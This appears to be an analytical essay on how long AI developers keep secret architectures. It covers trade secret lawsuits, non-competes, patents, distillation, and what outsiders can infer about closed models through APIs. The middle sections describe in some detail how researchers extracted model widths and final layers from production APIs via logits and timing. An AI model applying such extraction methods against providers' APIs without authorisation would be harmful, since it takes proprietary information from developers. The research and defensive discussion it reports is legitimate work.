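Trade secret theft is also a crime, but prosecutions are slow. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and they raised the number to more than 1,000 in a later indictment (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train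 large AI models.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but upheld those for theft. The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

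Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $25,000 according to Business Today, or $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

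The charges came nearly two years after the first uploads, and the sentence came more than four years after them. A ten-month lead would have ended long before a court acted. The penalty also looks small next to the $200 million pay packages that Meta reportedly offered researchers, though most people would still want to avoid prison and a public trial.

The case provides less evidence about how much a thief can gain. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and there is no public evidence that Zhisuan built anything like Google's system. The files also concerned infrastructure rather than a model's architecture.

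### xAI's suits against an engineer and against OpenAI

A civil court can move much faster. On 28 August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, unlawful computer access and fraud. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), the company alleged that he took its secrets after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI shares.

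Five days after xAI filed the suit, Judge Rita Lin barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or discussing it with anyone there. The order was to last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Li has denied wrongdoing, and xAI was still pursuing the case against him in June 2026.

If Li did have valuable secrets, the order may have kept them from OpenAI entirely. But xAI could act because it believed it had evidence of copied files, and a researcher who only remembers an architecture leaves no such evidence.

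xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives had left in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Lin dismissed the first version of this suit in February 2026. She found no allegation that OpenAI had encouraged the supposed thefts or that the recruits had used stolen secrets once they worked there. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her ruling that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation".

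xAI's quick victory over Li made this second case harder. Beck Reed Riden points out that because the order had kept Li from starting at OpenAI, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had benefited from his work there.

xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The company alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted secrets relating to Grok 4. Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the suit without allowing another revision, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

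A frontier developer can therefore hire from a competitor, ask the recruit about past projects and assign them similar work without much legal risk. By the previous section's estimate, three to five people who knew a secret architecture would join a major rival each year. In most of those cases, the former employer would probably have no better evidence than xAI had.

Apple also sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging a coordinated scheme to take secrets about consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. A month later, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Because the allegations concern devices, even a complete victory for Apple would settle little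 about trade secrets in model designs.

A court gave more help in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. In April 2026 a federal judge in California ordered one company not to use information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring the other's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). Employers may lawfully ask candidates about past work, but they can still misappropriate trade secrets in an interview.

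### Proving that a rival used the secret

A company that knows a former employee took its method still has to show that the new employer used it. In older industries, signs of use are often visible from outside, such as a competitor suddenly calling the company's customers or selling software with the same bugs. Beck Reed Riden argues that use is much harder to prove with a large AI model, because even its developers can't fully explain how it works.

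The most useful precedent comes from self-driving cars. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), WeRide accused its former chief executive and a former head of hardware of using its source code at a new company, AllRide. WeRide couldn't yet inspect AllRide's code, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the abilities AllRide demonstrated within ten weeks of one of the men leaving. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place, where WeRide's code would have needed it. The judge granted a preliminary injunction based on this evidence.

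An AI developer would have trouble making the same argument, that a rival's progress was implausibly fast. Rivals release better models every few months anyway, and a well-equipped one might take six to twelve months to adopt a recruit's architecture.

Theft of an architecture is easier to prove than theft of other secrets once the company can see the rival's records. The architecture is written in the code that runs the model, whereas a stolen trick for cleaning data may leave no recognisable mark on the finished model. The rival's records of its experiments could also show whether its researchers worked towards the design gradually or started with the finished version. The hard part is finding enough evidence beforehand to persuade a judge to open those records.

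Nobody has measured how much trade secret law lengthens an AI developer's lead. If it deterred a third of the leaks and a third of the transfers by departing staff, the total escape rate in the earlier example would fall from 1 to 0.83 a year, and the secret's median life would rise from 8.3 months to 10. A gain of a month or two seems plausible, and it takes little extra effort, since a serious developer would take most of the required precautions anyway.

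Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that attorneys attribute the rise in trade secret suits to competition for engineers and the scarcity of other legal protection for AI technology.

### Is distillation theft?

Trade secret law normally allows a customer to reverse-engineer a secret architecture from a model's public behaviour. Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is harder to classify, and no published decision settles whether it is misappropriation.

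A model's outputs are weak candidates for trade secrets, because the company sells them to anyone who pays. Some lawyers argue that the secret is the model's learned abilities as a whole. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out this theory, under which the owner offers only controlled access to the model, and collecting millions of answers extracts what the owner chose not to release.

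The closest appeals court decision is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that although anyone could look up a single quote, taking so many with a bot might still be an improper means of acquiring the whole collection. Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation.

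The Institute for Law & AI disagrees, and considers distillation very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim under current law. It distinguishes an earlier case that involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code. A distiller receives only answers that the model generates on request, which is closer to ordinary reverse engineering.

Breach of contract is a much easier claim. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that such a breach can amount to misappropriation, because the right to reverse-engineer belongs to someone who owns a product outright, whereas the user of an online model has only a conditional licence. It also argues that using fake accounts and hiding locations may count as improper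 means under the Act. The second argument seems stronger, but it would apply only to distillers who used deception, and they would still need to have taken something that qualifies as a secret.

In an early test case, OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers doctors' questions, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in February 2025, accusing it of extracting information through prompts, according to Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025). OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret and copyright claims before the court ruled on them. Its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, which concludes that developers should rely on strong terms of use and technical controls.

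British and European law looks no more favourable to the developer. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* argues that it is hard to treat outputs as confidential when thousands of users can see them. For now, distillation is therefore most likely a breach of contract rather than theft.

A contract claim offers weaker protection for a lead. It mainly applies to the customer who accepted the terms, and a developer may struggle to identify that customer or collect damages abroad. American companies may also hesitate to sue one another over distillation, because a lawsuit invites questions about whether the plaintiff does it too. According to Beck Reed Riden, Elon Musk admitted in testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

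### Non-compete clauses

Under a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a fixed time after leaving. Because the clause restricts the person, the employer doesn't need the evidence about information that trade secret law requires.

California has refused to enforce almost all non-compete clauses since 1872. Two state laws that took effect in 2024 strengthened the ban, and one of them voids the clauses regardless of where the employee signed them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state.

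Some other states let employers achieve a similar result without a non-compete clause by arguing "inevitable disclosure", meaning that a former employee can't do a very similar job without using the employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago used this reasoning to uphold an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at a rival drinks company for about five months. California's courts rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. A Californian AI company therefore has to show what the new employer actually did, which xAI failed to do.

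In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have extended California's approach to the whole country by banning nearly all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025, so the rules still differ from state to state.

Britain gives employers more power to restrict departing staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-competes with some of its British staff, lasting six months for some people who worked on Gemini and up to a year for some senior researchers. Google kept paying them during that time and said it used the clauses selectively. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information.

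British governments have considered restricting non-compete clauses. In 2023 the Conservative government promised a three-month limit but never passed it into law. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper with options that included a limit on length and a complete ban. It took comments until February 2026.

The table uses the earlier example to show how these clauses might affect the secret's median life, in months. It assumes that a departing employee tells a rival nothing during the non-compete, and that the rate at which secrets escape through staff movement then returns to normal.

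| Length of the clause | Everyone who knows the method has one | Only half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 months | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 6 months | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| 12 months | 11.9 | 9.8 |

A year-long non-compete clause for everyone is almost as effective as stopping departing staff from ever passing on the method, because the secret has probably leaked in some other way by the time the first of them can start work. But a company like Google, with researchers in both London and California, can bind only some of the people who know the method. The table also overstates the protection by assuming that nobody talks to a future colleague while waiting.

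Paying former staff during a one-year non-compete would cost the company little. If 50 people knew the method and 18% of them left each year, it would have nine salaries to pay. At $2 million each, a made-up figure, the total would be $18 million, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in about four hours by Epoch AI's estimate. The larger problem is recruitment, since a researcher may prefer an employer that won't keep them idle for a year in a field that changes every few months. DeepMind's recent losses to Anthropic and OpenAI also show that non-competes for some staff don't prevent large numbers of people from leaving.

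### Gilson's argument about Silicon Valley

Legal protections that help one company keep its lead may harm the industry around it. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the legal scholar Ronald Gilson asked why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead of Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Earlier work had credited a culture of changing jobs, which spread knowledge between companies. Gilson traced that culture to California's refusal to enforce non-competes, which Massachusetts did enforce. Trade secret law was similar in both states, and it didn't stop many employees from moving because it was too expensive to enforce.

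Gilson argued that no company would want to give up its non-competes while its rivals kept theirs, even if all of them would gain from skilled people moving more freely. California's ban solved this collective action problem by accident, since legislators had adopted it long before there was a technology industry. Aschenbrenner's case for shared security rules rests on a similar collective action problem, but he wanted to keep knowledge inside companies, whereas Gilson thought Silicon Valley had grown rich because it got out.

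Gilson's comparison involves only two regions, which differed in many other ways, so it can't show by itself that the law caused the difference. Michigan provides a better test of one step in the argument, that non-competes reduce job mobility. In 1985 the state repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, as part of a broader reform of competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors from job to job, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce the clauses. It found that inventors' job mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. The fall was about twice as large among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field.

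An 8% fall in the staff movement rate would add only about six days to the secret's median life in the example. This is much less than the table suggests, because the Michigan study averages over all inventors, including many who had no non-compete clause or no wish to join a competitor, while the table assumes the employer applies the clause to exactly the right people. The true effect at an AI company probably lies between the two. The study also measured only movement, so it doesn't show how much knowledge the prevented moves would have carried.

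### What a patent offers, and Google's transformer patent

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the inventor can prevent others from using it until about 20 years after filing. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, but an applicant who files only in the United States can ask for the application to be kept secret until the patent is granted.

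Google first filed for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, about three weeks before "Attention Is All You Need" appeared, and received it in October 2019. By then OpenAI had released two generations of GPT. The patent's main claim describes an encoder joined to a decoder, so it may not cover GPT models, which use only the decoder. However, Google later obtained a separate patent on decoder-only designs.

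There is no public record of Google suing anyone over either patent. It may fear countersuits, since every large AI company uses techniques that others invented. Google's patent on the most important architecture of the past decade doesn't seem to have given it even a month's lead.

A company seeking to patent a new architecture would first have to show that the law allows a patent on it. American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, which usually include mathematics. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the federal appeals court for patent cases rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and plan television broadcasts. It held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data isn't enough to qualify for a patent.

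A US Patent Office decision later that year, *Ex parte Desjardins*, was more encouraging. It concerned a DeepMind patent application for a method of training a model on new tasks without losing its ability at old ones. A review panel that included the office's director found the method eligible for patenting because it improved how the model itself worked, and the office then made the decision a binding precedent for its examiners. The panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place. An architecture that cuts training compute resembles DeepMind's method far more than Recentive's scheduling. But the decision doesn't bind the courts, which could still take a stricter view.

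Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* notes that a patent owner would probably have to prove that the rival's internal design falls within the claims, not just that the two models behave alike. A rival that keeps its models closed discloses very little about that design. It could also train them in another country, where an American patent doesn't apply.

Architecture patents would therefore be easiest to enforce against developers that publish their weights, because anyone can inspect their designs. If DeepSeek had patented latent attention, it could have identified Moonshot and Mistral as users from the models they released, but it couldn't have known whether OpenAI owed it licensing fees.

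### Choosing between a patent and secrecy

Suppose a company has just finished testing an architecture that gives a tenfold gain and will release its first model that uses it in six months. The company can apply for a patent now or rely on secrecy.

The company can apply for a patent, keep the design secret for 18 months, and withdraw the application shortly before the office publishes it. With a total escape rate of 1 a year, the secret has only a 22% chance of lasting that long. If rivals already have the method by then, publication does the company little harm. If they don't, withdrawing preserves a secret that would last a median of eight more months. At an escape rate of 0.2, the chance of reaching 18 months is 74%, and publishing then would end a secret that would otherwise last a median of three and a half more years. The company may not know which of these situations it is in.

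If the patent took as long as the transformer's, the office would grant it 29 months after the first filing. With an escape rate of 1, there is a 91% chance that somebody else has the method by then, and the company couldn't have obtained a court order against them before the grant. A patent therefore adds nothing to the lead during the first two years. After that, it could in principle slow rivals for a long time, if the company could detect the infringement and the architecture were still worth using. Even then, an American judge could let an infringer keep using the invention and only make it pay.

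A developer that keeps an architecture secret also risks a rival finding the same architecture, patenting it and trying to stop the developer from using it. The developer's secret use wouldn't invalidate the rival's patent, because the public never had access to the design.

American law gives the company a prior-user defence if it used the invention commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the rival filed. If the company released its model in month 6, the defence would cover it against patents filed from month 18 onwards. It might bring that date forward by arguing that training a commercial model counts as use, but courts have hardly tested the defence. At the earlier example's rate of independent discovery, a rival has a 45% chance of finding the architecture within those 18 months. Most rivals would also keep it secret. If one in ten filed for a patent,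 the risk of a patent that the defence doesn't cover would be about 5%.

The defence has limits even when it applies. The company needs strong evidence, so it should keep dated records of its experiments and training runs. It can't license the right to others, and can transfer it only along with the business that uses it. Rules differ in other countries. In Britain, for example, serious preparations before the rival's filing date can be enough, with no one-year minimum.

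The company can't postpone the choice indefinitely either. Under American law, an inventor who sells the results of a secret process for more than a year loses the right to patent it, as the federal appeals court for patent cases confirmed in *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024). If the company releases its model in month 6, it has to file by month 18. Withdrawing an earlier application just before publication would therefore usually mean giving up the patent for good. Because the withdrawn application would never be published, it also wouldn't block a rival's later patent.

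In this example, a closed developer would probably choose secrecy over a patent, because it could rarely enforce the patent and there is only a small risk that a rival would obtain one. A patent would make more sense if the company planned to release the model's weights, since the architecture would become public anyway and a patent would at least offer a chance of payment. It would also make more sense if competitors could work out the design just by using the model.

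## What outsiders can infer from a model they can use

When a developer sells access to a model, its rivals can use it too. They can measure how the model answers, how fast it responds and what it costs, though they can't see the code or the weights. So far, researchers have mostly worked out a model's size this way, and only rarely anything about its design.

### What output probabilities revealed in 2024

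Customers' programs usually reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer. In early 2024, some APIs also returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and let customers raise or lower the probability of specific tokens. Two research groups found at about the same time that these features exposed part of the model's structure.

Both used the last step of the calculation. Just before it picks a token, a language model holds a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this list, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

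scores = W h

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but a typical model's width is a few thousand, so the 100,000 scores can't all vary independently. Similarly, a point on a tilted sheet of paper has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet. Once the number of sufficiently different sets of scores researchers have collected equals the model's width, every further set is a combination of those they already have. Researchers can therefore find the width by counting how many such sets they need to reach that stage.

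In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the widths of three older OpenAI models for $1 or $2 each: 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. For under $20 they also extracted the whole final layer of ada and babbage, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that the outputs can't resolve. Measuring the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 for one version and $800 for another. OpenAI confirmed that result but asked the researchers not to publish it.

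In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their data suggested it was at most about 4,650, and they guessed 4,096 because developers tend to choose powers of two.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block such measurements or make them more expensive. The changes made the APIs less useful to customers, who had used the adjustable probabilities for things like blocking unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues also described a decoy that doesn't require changing the API. By padding the final layer, they made GPT-2 Small look as if it had a width of 1,024 instead of its actual 768.

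Neither result came close to revealing an architecture. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the final layer, because the rest of the calculation isn't linear. Finlayson and colleagues didn't think knowing the width would help a competitor improve its own model.

### What researchers can still measure

The 2024 methods no longer work on most commercial APIs, but *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the probability of each token the model produces. On 32 open models with known dimensions, it estimated the width with an average error of 23%.

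They then estimated the number of layers from the response time. For a long prompt of ℓ tokens, they modelled the time as

T ≈ α + β L d ℓ²

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, and α and β come from timing models whose size is known. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 50% on average.

The method is expensive and gives only a rough answer. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The largest tests involved about 20 billion separate requests, which a provider would probably notice. The biggest model in the study had only 30 billion weights, so the errors for a frontier model could be quite different.

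The formula also assumes a fairly standard transformer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models had a different slope from the rest. This may be because most of their layers replace full attention with a kind that needs less compute, but Ellis and colleagues didn't test that. An unknown architecture could distort the size estimate in the same way, and the poor fit would be a clue that something had changed.

Outsiders have used response times to infer a design choice at least once. Some providers store their work on recent prompts and respond faster when a new prompt starts the same way. If the two prompts end differently, this works only in a decoder-only transformer, where the model's work on each token doesn't depend on later ones. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found this speedup in an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers for search,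 and concluded that the model was decoder-only, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

At least five providers made changes after hearing about the problem, such as no longer sharing stored prompts between customers. Ending this sharing protects privacy, but a customer could still time its own repeated prompts. In any case, the finding only showed which of two well-known designs OpenAI had used.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

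Even an API that returns only text gives some indication of a model's size, because a model has to store facts in its weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from easy to very obscure. Among 93 open models, those with ten times as many weights scored about 16 percentage points higher. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how well models could continue passages from famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and calculated a minimum size for each model.

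The table compares their results for four closed models, in billions of weights.

| Model | Minimum size (Nikolić) | 90% range (Li) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 503–5,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 240–2,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 334–3,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 677–6,900 |

The two sets of results are compatible mainly because both are so imprecise. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's central estimate was 122 billion weights and Li's was about 2.2 trillion. Nikolić's method gives low figures for mixture-of-experts models. On 16 open ones, its minimum estimate ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Li's method gives low figures for models that often decline to answer. Its estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more refusals rather than a smaller model.

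Li also found that, at a given size, open models released between 2023 and mid-2026 didn't get measurably better at recalling obscure facts. The test is therefore useful for estimating a model's size, but it would reveal almost nothing about the kind of progress a secret architecture would bring. If a new design stored more facts per weight, the test would overestimate the model's size.

### Price, speed and context length

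Analysts also estimate a model's size from its price and speed. Li puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more, because price and speed also depend on the chips, the number of requests the provider processes together and the precision of the stored weights. A price cut could result from a better architecture, newer chips or a thinner profit margin.

Combining signals helps a little. A model with the knowledge of a trillion-weight model but the price and speed of a much smaller one is probably a mixture of experts. *The qs Inequality* (2026) traces the difference in speed mainly to the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The time per token also depends on communication between chips and on attention, but attention takes about as long in a mixture of experts as in an ordinary transformer. An outsider could therefore suspect a change in attention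 if a model slowed down unusually little as its text got longer, and a change elsewhere if its speed differed from other models' just as much on short texts.

Very long context at a nearly flat cost per token would be the clearest sign of a new design. In a standard transformer, going from 100,000 to 1 million tokens multiplies the arithmetic of attention by 100. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) describes the state-space model, an alternative that summarises earlier text in a store of fixed size. Its arithmetic would grow only tenfold, and its memory use while generating text wouldn't grow at all. But a transformer that skips most of the comparisons between tokens could scale similarly, so rivals would know that attention had changed but not what had replaced it.

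Speed also depends on how well engineers have written the code. The layer studied in *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) at first took 2.48 times as long as attention. Once the code for both was optimised, with no change to the design, it took 1.12 times as long. A rival timing the first version would have badly misjudged the architecture.

Outsiders can infer even less from hardware orders. Developers buy chips long in advance and use them for research, training and serving customers. An order with unusually little memory per chip might reflect a design that stores less for each token, or just a memory shortage. Public statements can be more informative about results than about methods. For example, rivals learned from McCandlish's statement about training compute that Anthropic's methods were efficient, but not what they were.

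### Which changes would show

Two models can have the same width, depth and number of weights and still perform different calculations. Width is how many numbers pass from one layer to the next, and the architecture also determines what each layer does with them.

The switch from the LSTM to the transformer would probably have been visible through an API. An LSTM does the same amount of work for each new token however long the text is, while a transformer does more as the text grows. A careful outsider could have noticed this, but would still have had to invent queries, keys and values. Latent attention would also leave a trace because it reduces the memory needed for long texts. Several other designs do this too.

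A better layer with the same interface would be much harder to detect. Suppose a company found one that took in and passed on the same lists of numbers, needed the same amount of arithmetic to run, and learned as much from a tenth of the training compute. Price, speed and context length could all stay the same. Customers would only see better answers, which could equally come from better data or more reinforcement learning. Nikolić points out that outsiders who don't know a model's size can't even rule out that it is bigger.

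### What a rival's success reveals

Rivals can infer from a model's better answers that a large improvement is possible. Suppose that before seeing those answers, a rival has ten ideas for new architectures and gives each a 2% chance of a tenfold gain. A large test of one idea costs $50 million, and success would be worth $1.5 billion. The expected payoff of each test is $30 million, which is less than its cost, so the rival runs none of them.

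Then a competitor releases a model with an obvious tenfold gain. If the company knows that the gain came from an architecture, and thinks there is an even chance that the idea is on its own list, each of the ten ideas now has a 5% chance of being the right one. The expected value of each test rises to $75 million, and all ten become worthwhile. But if the company thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that architecture was responsible, each idea's chance is about 3% and the expected value is $45 million, still slightly too low to justify a test. So if outsiders are unsure what caused a gain, the secret can be almost as well protected as if they had never seen the gain.

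In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o without publishing the design. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored GPT-4o at 0.929 on an image-editing test where the best earlier system they cite had scored 0.572. They also tried to infer its architecture by generating 10,000 images with each of two known designs and training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier consistently matched GPT-4o's images to the design that ends with diffusion, a process that turns random noise into a picture step by step.

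The classifier had only two labels to choose from, so it would have given one of them to a third design too. Yan and colleagues also had a hint from OpenAI, an "Easter egg" image that showed a transformer feeding a diffusion model, but they were still left with four possible designs. *VTBench* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. When GPT-4o copied unreadable text, it turned the text into sensible words, which *VTBench* takes as evidence that the model generates images token by token rather than by diffusion.

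By May 2025, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had adopted the suspected combination of a transformer and a diffusion model in *BLIP3-o* without waiting for a definite answer. They noted that the best design within this combination "remains unclear", tested three versions, and built an open model with 8 billion weights. It scored 0.84 on a test of how accurately images follow instructions, the same score Yan and colleagues had measured for GPT-4o.

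That doesn't mean the open model had caught up in general, because the test is narrow and part of the training data came from GPT-4o itself. Several earlier open systems had already used the same basic combination, but GPT-4o's success and OpenAI's hint gave Chen and colleagues a reason to concentrate on it. Within about two months they had a working system, though they didn't know whether its details matched OpenAI's.

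### How much limiting access would help

In the earlier example of how long a secret lasts, inference had a rate of 0.1 a year and independent discovery 0.4, out of a total of 1. The table shows how the secret's median remaining life after release would change if the API revealed nothing, and if the model's success doubled the rate of independent discovery (the doubling is a guess).

| | API reveals some clues | API reveals nothing |
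|---|---|---|
| Success doesn't affect rivals' research | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
| Success doubles independent discovery | 5.9 months | 6.4 months |

In this example, an API that revealed nothing about the architecture would add less than a month to the developer's lead, while the news of success would shorten it by more than two months. Rivals could rarely infer a complete architecture from using the model alone. More often, what they inferred would help them choose which experiments to run, and they would still have to find a version that worked at scale.

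A developer can easily hide token probabilities, limit suspicious traffic and make response times less regular. It could also cap the length of prompts, which would hide the most revealing speed differences, but customers would lose a useful feature. None of these measures hides how good the answers are. If the developer offered the model only to selected customers, fewer outsiders could measure it, but news of a large improvement would probably still spread.

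A company could hide both the model's behaviour and its success by using it only internally, but it would give up the revenue the model could have earned. Even then, it would have to keep its results secret, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves.

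## Training on a rival's outputs

A rival that can't work out a model's architecture can still distil the model by training its own on the original's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial, and is probably a breach of contract rather than theft.

### From prompts to a student model

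The developer of the weaker model, the "student", usually works in four steps:

1. It chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs in real software.
2. It sends them to the stronger "teacher" model and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student, which has already been through pretraining, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

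Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained students on the teacher's full output probabilities, which contain more information than its text. Suppose a text begins "The road is", and the teacher gives "closed" a probability of 60%, "blocked" 30% and "open" 10%. A student that receives all three numbers can learn them from one example, whereas one that receives only text sees a single word, perhaps "closed". The training losses for one token are

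full probabilities: −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

text alone: −ln q(w)

where p is the teacher's probability for each token v in the vocabulary, q is the student's, and w is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to p, the text loss averages out to the full loss over many samples. Text can therefore teach the same thing in principle, but it takes many more examples.

A company that distils its own model can use the model's full output probabilities, but its rivals usually get only text because developers have restricted what their APIs return.

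### What distillation leaves behind

A model's text and probabilities don't contain its architecture. Training on them pushes the student model towards similar answers, but the student still computes those answers with its own architecture. A company that trains a transformer on the answers of a model with a secret, better design still has a transformer. It had to pretrain the model at a transformer's cost, and it pays a transformer's cost for every token it serves.

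Suppose company A has a secret architecture, and company B has distilled A's model into a transformer that gets the same benchmark score but costs, say, five times as much to run.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of serving a million tokens | $1 | $5 |
| Profit per million tokens at a price of $6 | $5 | $1 |
| Profit per million tokens at a price of $4 | $3 | −$1 |
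| Tokens that $1 billion of computing can serve | 1,000 trillion | 200 trillion |

Once B arrives, A can no longer charge whatever customers would pay for a unique model. But A can charge $4 and still make a profit, while B would lose money at that price. A could also let its model reason five times as long on each question without spending more than B, which would probably raise A's score and break the tie.

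B might respond by distilling into a smaller student that costs less to run, but the student would probably lose skills that its training examples didn't cover. A can also shrink its own model, and has the model's full output probabilities to train with, so the cost gap would tend to return. For the next generation, B again needs more compute than A to pretrain an equally good base, and it has to wait for A's release before it can copy the new skills.

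A rival can also use a strong model as a research assistant for its own architecture work, rather than copying the model's design. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba collected training data from Claude and also used it to advance its work on model architecture.

### How much ability a student picks up

Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests of coding, factual knowledge and problem solving showed little improvement, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised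 style but not its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

Imitation became more effective with reasoning models, because their answers can include the intermediate steps. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several open models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, its reasoning model. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8%. The same base model scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, so for a model of this size, copying a stronger one worked much better than learning by trial and error.

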